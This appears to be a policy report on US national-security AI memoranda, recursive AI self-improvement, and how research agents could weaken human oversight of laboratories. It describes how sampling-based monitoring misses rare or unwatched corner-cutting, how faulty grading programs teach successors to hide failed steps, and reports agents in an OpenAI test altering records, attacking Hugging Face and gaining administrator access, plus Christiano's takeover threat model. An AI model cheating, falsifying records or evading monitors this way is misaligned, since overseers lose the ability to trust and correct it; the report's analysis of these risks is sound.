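| Who tests | AISI for unclassified tests; the NSA and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security had roles in classified ones | National security agencies, with standard methods from the Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence |
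| What they test | Frontier models, for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models | AI systems that agencies adopt, for security and proper functioning |
| At what stage | Before public release | On adoption and during use |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | Yes, but it may lose the contract |
| Who is told | The developer, the National Security Adviser and other agencies; the President at least once a year | No public rule on test results; the test methods go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director |

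Trump's approach gives officials more power over the models they buy. They can require a test and keep monitoring the system after it enters service, whereas AISI could only ask. The memorandum does not cover models that no security agency buys, even dangerous ones. CAISI could still test such a model if its developer agreed, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary route.

Neither memorandum gives the government a way to see how AI laboratories use their own models internally. Under NSPM-11, an agency could buy a model that was doing much of the work of building its successor, find it controllable as an intelligence analyst's assistant, and never ask how the laboratory was using it.

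### Implementation

Trump set eleven tasks with deadlines. Four were due after 90 days, on 3 September 2026: an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, the classified annex, and the computing plan that includes the test range. Seven were due after 120 days, on 3 October: the risk strategy, the test methods, the partnerships with companies, faster procurement, exchanges of data and models between agencies, a training curriculum, and a reserve of outside experts.

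No update to the directive on autonomous weapons seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that hardware and software undergo rigorous testing.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, thought an update made sense given how quickly the technology was changing, but noted that its contents were unknown. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposed that the Pentagon treat the software that selects targets as part of a weapon system, along with the drone that strikes them. Even that broader definition would leave out research agents, because the directive does not apply to autonomous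 systems that are not weapons.

The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. In a memo of 30 November, officials told a new Autonomous Warfare Command to aim to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Senators have tried to put some of the current directive's testing rules into law. Their defence bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

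It is not clear which of the other ten tasks agencies have completed. Some of the results may never be public, because the annex is classified and Trump provided for publishing the test methods only "where appropriate". The policy for governing AI could have considerable force if it appears. Trump assigned it to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump issued a week after signing NSPM-11, orders agencies to comply with the committee's directives and standards for national security systems.

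The evidence is better on whether the Pentagon was ready to monitor its AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by Congress's audit office, the GAO, on 14 October 2026, examined how the department was applying its own principles for responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The division responsible for putting the principles into practice had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. In April, 29 of the 64 planned efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

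The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is half of Trump's definition of controllability, and the department cannot know when to correct a system it does not monitor.

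The staffing and progress figures date from before NSPM-11, so they describe the department's starting point. Hegseth had already said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### Assessments of the memorandum

The administration argues that soldiers need the best available AI and must be able to count on it in a crisis. In its fact sheet, the White House accused Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" in NSM-25 and leaving them dependent on single suppliers. It presented the chain of command as the safeguard, because the people elect a president, who directs commanders, who answer for the AI they use. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a military system, but it is less useful for automated research because nobody in that chain supervises a laboratory's staff or its agents.

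Horowitz found more continuity than change. He pointed out that experts from both parties had long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI, and that Biden's memorandum was consistent with this. But he questioned whether anyone would trust Trump's White House to carry out the policy, given its expansive view of presidential power. Nguyen was more favourable. He thought that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate, and that Trump had found a way to adopt it quickly while building the means to check it.

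The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was much more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that Trump had scrapped Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses without replacing it. It also complained that his privacy language refers to "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

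The memorandum does lack a framework, as critics say, but the policy due in September could fill part of the gap. Trump wanted that policy to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses. Until agencies have such a policy, they must keep AI controllable with little instruction on how to do it.

Klare saw a turn towards caution, citing the testing requirements, the ban on unlawful surveillance and the power to end contracts. He attributed the change partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded the restrictions their developers set. The memorandum is more cautious than Trump's policies of 2025, but it compares less well with Biden's NSM-25, which also provided for testing and included dangers unrelated to government purchases. Some of the restraints Klare listed do more to protect the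 government from its suppliers than to protect people from AI.

Nguyen wanted Congress to write the memorandum's main provisions into law and to pay for independent evaluation. But if Congress only copied the existing text, laboratories could still automate their own research without telling the government.

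## How capable research agents could weaken human oversight

Neither presidential memorandum regulates the agents that laboratories use for their own research. People who worry about these agents expect AI research to speed up and become harder for staff to check as agents take over more of it. They also expect governments to know too little about this research because laboratories keep most of it secret. Control would be lost only if AI systems also acted against people's wishes and people failed to notice or could not stop them.

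### How AI research could feed on itself

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on (Transformer, *When AI starts writing itself*, 2025). Such improvements allow more research on the same computers. Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) then speeds up or gradually stops depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

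Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought illustrated this in 2025 with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers has doubled.

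Economists express the same idea as an equation. Let A be the level of software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The percentage by which A grows each month is proportional to:

R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research, effort (R) can grow in proportion to the level of the software (A). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β exceeds 1.

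Suppose that λ is 1 and that each doubling of software makes further progress 1.6 times as hard. Effort also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. The table compares this with two cases in which difficulty rises faster.

| Rise in difficulty with each doubling | λ/β | Months for the first five doublings |
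|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.47 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |
| 2 times | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 times | 0.76 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 |

In the accelerating case, ten doublings take about 54 months, compared with 120 months at a steady pace. If the acceleration continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within five years, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore set a ceiling on how good software can get and made the returns to research fall as software approached it.

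### Computing power and human bottlenecks

An agent may think of a hundred experiments in an hour, but the laboratory still needs processors to run them. Davidson and Houlden accounted for this by dividing research effort into thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of processors is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies total effort by only 1.4. With this limit, progress in the accelerating example slows down instead, and the doublings take 12, 13.6 and 15.4 months.

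The two researchers also imagined an AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each working 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. Their median guess was that software progress would initially be only eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32.

Nobody knows how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four laboratories between 2014 and 2024, but a later paper they co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls the findings inconclusive. In practice, the number of processors is also not fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year. Better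 models also bring in money for more chips.

Tasks that only people can do also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at their old pace. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28, which is only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. This limit rises as AI takes on more tasks, reaching twentyfold at 95%, because, as Eth and Davidson pointed out, all the human researchers could then concentrate on the last 5%.

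However, this limit may not protect oversight, because the work left to people may be checking what the agents did. If people spend those 20 days on review, a company that drops it can finish in 8 days instead of 28. A company gains more by leaving people out when they are much slower than the agents.

Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest jumps and then levels off. Similarly, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind if AI is much better at some parts of model training than others.

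Some sceptics point to obstacles outside the laboratory. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in models from wider economic effects, which also depend on how quickly people adopt the models. Slow adoption would give society more time to adjust, but it would do little to strengthen oversight inside a laboratory, where the newest model may already be helping to build the next.

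### Estimates of the feedback

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They avoided using RSI as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that needs no people. They asked instead whether the feedback was strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep improving faster even if the laboratory added no staff or processors. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They did not find overwhelming evidence that shortages of data, processors or experiments would limit progress, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

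The full paper roughly estimates whether AI is increasing research effort enough to sustain an acceleration. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The paper's figures imply that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, that gain would also have to roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the increase was about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

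Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return on each point has been rising. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

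Davidson and Houlden were more inclined to expect acceleration. They estimated the equivalent of λ/β at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from 1.4, an estimate for image-recognition software, and raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers can improve a model after its main training. They then cut it to 1.2 to allow for limited processors and diminishing returns. Most of these adjustments were judgement calls, and a further cut of one fifth would have put the result below 1.

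They concluded that full automation would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, with about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. But they assumed that a company would not pause to let people understand the work, check its safety or assess legal risks, which means it would already have given up much of its oversight.

For the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that the growth rate of a key measure of AI progress would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% from the experts and 8% from the forecasters. Several prominent forecasters have since come to expect faster progress, largely because METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

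The speed of progress may also be a poor warning sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory could pass that point before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Progress could also be fast while the number was below 1, for example because the laboratory had hired more people.

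It is unclear whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself. But even without that acceleration, oversight could weaken if agents produce work faster than people can check it.

### Less time to test each generation

If a laboratory needs eight weeks to test a new model thoroughly and builds a new generation every 26 weeks, testing fills 31% of the cycle. If research agents cut the cycle to 13 weeks, the same testing fills 62%. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

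A laboratory could avoid the delay by letting the model work while the tests run. But in a 13-week cycle, the model would then spend eight weeks working on its successor before staff saw the results. If the results were bad, staff would have to decide how much of that work to throw away.

Laboratories can shorten some tests by running them in parallel or having agents write them. Tests that depend on people or on waiting for a rare failure are harder to speed up. METR's staff needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A review of that length would take up 42% of a 26-week cycle and 85% of a 13-week one.

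A laboratory could hold the cycle at 26 weeks and do more testing in the time that agents save, instead of starting the next generation as soon as it can. Whether it does depends on its managers, its competitors and any rules it has to follow.

### Less of the work read and understood

The policy writer Dean Ball predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that almost all of it would be AI. If 2,000 people supervised 200,000 agents, each person would be responsible for 100, and spending five minutes a day on each agent would take more than eight hours.

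Some of this change has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. To read every line, an engineer would have to read about eight times as fast. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but said that it had not reached fully autonomous self-improvement and that such self-improvement was not inevitable.

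A laboratory could oversee its agents as managers oversee large organisations, without reading everything. Staff could check a random sample of jobs, read all changes to the most sensitive code and require agents to keep records. Sampling works well for common mistakes. If an agent cuts corners in one job out of ten, a person who checks 50 random jobs will almost certainly find a case. But if it does so in one job out of 10,000, or only when it detects that nobody is checking, the sample will probably include no cases.

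Laboratories can also use AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. In October 2026, safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that this would become necessary because people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026). AI reviewers can read far more code than people can, but staff then have to know whether the reviewers are reliable. This is difficult if they come from the same family of models as the agents and tend to miss the same faults.

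### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Developers used to write most of a new model's training data, grading programs and tests themselves, or collect them from other people. If an older model now produces them, its faults can affect the new model.

Suppose a research agent writes a program to grade the next model's reports, and the program gives high marks to confident reports even when they leave out failed steps. The next model then learns to leave those steps out. When that model writes the grading program for its successor, it is unlikely to penalise the omissions, and its reports to staff are less likely to mention the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects something similar on a larger scale, writing in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that if AI could do all parts of AI research, its output would probably become more misaligned with each cycle of development.

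Even a small risk in each generation adds up. If every generation had a 5% chance of picking up a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one would be 40% after ten generations and 64% after twenty. Twenty generations take ten years with a 26-week cycle and five years with a 13-week cycle.

This calculation assumes that each generation is as risky as the last and that nobody finds old faults. Both assumptions could be too pessimistic. A laboratory can train a model from scratch, keep some tests that no AI has seen or edited, and compare the work of models from different families. A good research agent may also find faults that people introduced. Inherited faults are most dangerous when the same model writes the training data, the grading program and the final test, because no independent check remains.

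### Fewer people who could notice or object

Today, a laboratory that wants to skip a safety test or hide a bad result needs the cooperation of many engineers. Some may refuse, complain to managers, or tell a journalist or regulator. If agents run the experiments and write the code, a few executives could skip the test or hide the result with hardly anyone else knowing.

Unlike the other routes, this one can occur when the agents are working exactly as instructed. People would still control the AI, but their colleagues would no longer check them. Losing that check could also make an AI system's misbehaviour harder to spot, since engineers often notice faults by accident while working on something else.

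Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Oversight could weaken even as companies grow, if each person understood a smaller part of a much larger operation. A company could counter this by requiring several people to approve important decisions and by keeping records of agents' work that managers cannot delete. Agents might also report misconduct, though staff would have to trust an AI system to judge what counted as misconduct.

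### Could safety research keep pace?

Agents that speed up AI development can also speed up safety work. If development becomes twice as fast and the eight-week test shrinks to four weeks, the test still takes up 31% of the cycle, which falls from 26 weeks to 13. On this measure, oversight weakens only if checking speeds up less than development.

Ball thinks AI safety would become far harder, and perhaps impossible, without AI tools. He notes that every leading laboratory relies on AI to monitor agents, protect its computers and study how models work. Simon Lermen, by contrast, argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that oversight breaks down at scale and that automation will speed up AI capabilities more than research on keeping AI aligned with people's intentions. He warns that this could lead to a failure from which people could not recover.

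AI development could plausibly advance faster than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics. An agent trying to make a training program faster can measure its success within minutes. Success is harder to measure when an agent is trying to make a model honest, because a model that has become honest and one that has become better at hiding lies may give the same answers in a test.

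The advantage can change, however. Much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as building monitoring software, which agents can do quickly. A laboratory also decides how many agents and processors to give to safety. Lermen's argument is strongest for questions that no existing test can settle, because extra agents could produce many more answers without anyone knowing which were right.

### Weak and strong recursion

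Ball thinks people confuse weak recursion with strong recursion. In a November 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described recursion as weak when a technology is an important input for making more or better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Recursion is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which, as far as he knows, has never happened.

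By this definition, delegated research is weak recursion, even if agents write all the code. Fully AI-directed research would be strong recursion. Ball saw ample evidence that laboratories were using weak recursion on a large scale, but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR had measured faster progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspected that human researchers usually specified those tasks.

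Ball works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI companies, and he wants the largest companies to accept outside evaluators and disclose worrying incidents. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, because the same research could produce new medicines, new materials and better safety tools.

The distinction is useful for deciding what to regulate. A law against all feedback from AI to AI research would cover programming tools that laboratories have used for years. But weak recursion can also damage oversight. If the development cycle gets shorter, an eight-week test takes up more of it, even if a person chose every research question. An engineer can also approve a faulty grading program without reading it. Ball himself thinks that weak recursion could produce faster progress than before and make the best AI systems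 considerably more dangerous.

A laboratory could also move from weak to strong recursion without ever clearly deciding to. Managers might first let agents choose small experiments, then larger ones, and end up approving nearly everything the agents proposed. People would still formally direct the research, but whether they had any real control would depend on how often they could tell a bad proposal from a good one.

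### Secrecy, theft and rivalry

Governments can learn little about a laboratory's pace of progress from the models it sells. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that analysts can see the recent acceleration only when they include the unreleased models. Officials who followed only public releases could therefore notice a change months late.

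Secrecy matters for national security because a government may need time to prepare. If a laboratory develops a model that is much better at hacking, officials have to protect power stations and military networks before a criminal or a foreign state gets a similar model, and they cannot start until they know the model exists. The laboratory could tell them in confidence, but it might fear a leak or government interference.

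The danger Clymer and colleagues described, that thieves could build on stolen AI, grows as research agents improve. Christiano worries that theft would also make it hard to slow down. If a laboratory paused because its newest model was dangerous, and a foreign state stole that model, the laboratory would be in a close race with a less careful rival. Responding to Christiano in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that protecting a model from a state seems impossible once the model runs in data centres around the world, but that a model kept inside the company has at least some chance of staying secure.

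Security and oversight conflict to some extent. Keeping a model inside the laboratory makes it harder to steal but leaves fewer outsiders able to find its faults. Giving a few trusted inspectors access on the company's premises would reduce the conflict, though each inspector is another person who could leak information.

Competition could add to the pressure, because a laboratory that expects to fall further behind every month has a strong reason to cut its testing. In the example where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, a laboratory with a six-month lead is at first half a doubling ahead, so its software is 1.4 times as good as its rival's. By the fifth doubling, the same six-month lead makes its software more than twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies or countries.

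A growing lead could also give the leader time to stop and check its work. But the leader would need to know it was ahead, and secrecy makes that difficult. Mowshowitz thinks Americans worry too much about rivals simply catching up, even if the top laboratories paused for a long time. He takes theft more seriously.

### Paul Christiano's case for high risk

Christiano combined many of these arguments in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots practical and was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

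In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happened on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a single person facing the US military. This would be an extreme loss of human control. He thought the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped it would be much lower in practice, but still considered it exceptionally high with realistic government action.

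Christiano argued that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and that the resulting models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example was a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents altered records, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and gained administrator access to the system running the test. Christiano thought much more capable agents could do irreversible damage if they acted the same way.

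He then argued that such agents might arrive soon. He said AI had made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and machine learning was similar enough that the same could happen there. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning was "messier" and depended more on computing power, but said it also attracted more investment. He also cited a test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now completed about 40%.

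Mathematics suits AI systems better than AI research does in one respect, because they can easily check many proofs by computer, whereas a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. The freelance jobs are closer to ordinary work, but they do not show that an agent can choose a good research direction. Both examples support Christiano's claim that AI abilities can improve suddenly, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI research will keep accelerating. He put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from one half two months earlier, but said the data behind this gave him little confidence.

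Finally, he argued that powerful AI systems could win a conflict with people, perhaps by using hacking, political persuasion, robots or new weapons. Shutting them down could be difficult because companies and governments would depend on them, and because the systems could interfere with attempts to coordinate a shutdown. He therefore wanted developers to slow down before reaching that point.

The most disputed step in the argument is the one from cheating on a test to seizing power. Introducing the lectures, Wiblin says the OpenAI incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, but adds that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's concerns, expects many people to doubt that such an incident could grow into a disaster. An agent might stop once it had its high score, or staff might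 notice in time. Neither is certain, and the four routes to weaker oversight would make staff less likely to notice.

Christiano's probabilities are, as he said, personal judgements, and they changed quickly. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In a November podcast, he said the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The change came partly from the results in mathematics and partly from METR's work at Anthropic. Christiano complained that AI companies held most of the information that would show whether he was right.

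## How much AI research is automated so far

Outsiders got their best view of automated AI research in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let METR study its internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in October, and other researchers had found that agents still failed at open-ended research. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A company can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. An agent that can't finish a project alone can still save a researcher weeks of work.

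### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held roughly fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

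Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and an answer that is easy to check, as many programming problems do. The team was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

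The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the unreleased models explain the difference, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

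METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and sets of tests, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9, with most close to 2. When it included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests than they do.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. As Rodriguez explains, Ord objects that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores show a smaller change in pace. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

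A more basic weakness is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's models could be improving more slowly at messier work. But the index could also understate progress, because the best models are close to the top score on many of its tests. METR noted that scores in mathematics had not accelerated much, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

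### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. By that estimate, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. It thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and that AI's share had grown since.

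The timing supports this account, since progress picked up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but none easily explains why it lasted a year. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

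Anthropic staff described Claude mainly as an assistant. They told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although they saw "signs of life". Anthropic's figures suggest that this is changing quickly. According to Rodriguez, in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter under human supervision, which would count as delegated research.

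METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, processors or better algorithms. It found no significant obstacle, but its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in the result.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the possible obstacles. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions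 matched his own.

The redactions limit outside criticism. Ord's objection is a good one as far as the test scores are concerned, but the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about what it meant. The estimate of a doubling is therefore a well-informed team's judgement that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can reproduce.

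### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the average estimate with Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

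People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an early 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then and Anthropic's staff know them well, so the staff's error may be smaller. The trial is still a good reason not to accept a survey figure without other evidence.

In a later survey by METR (2026), people who used AI tools reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Presumably some of the extra work was worth little. In response to one question about value, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

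What people mean by a productivity figure also matters. Anthropic had earlier published a fourfold figure from a staff survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. It thought a gain that large very unlikely.

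### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, but code is easier to count than productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the rise meant for research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion (Kwa, 2026).

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Let M be the increase in code and β (here, the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding) be one half. In a standard economic model, research output per person then rises by:

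M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If coding output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changed when Kwa varied how easily coding could replace other work. His other adjustments had a larger effect.

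| Assumption about the extra code | Rise in research output per person |
|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as the old code | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than critical code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The figure for longer code comes from METR's 2025 trial and is very uncertain. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Kwa doubted that wordiness explained much of this increase, since AI was already writing most of the code when it began. A harder problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues had AI build to draw the connections between the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, not counting any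 help with other work.

A laboratory's research doesn't speed up by the same amount, because experiments also need processors. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing capacity to the power of 0.45. With the same number of processors, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by a factor of 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.8. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research. So a laboratory could produce eight times as much code while doing research less than twice as fast.

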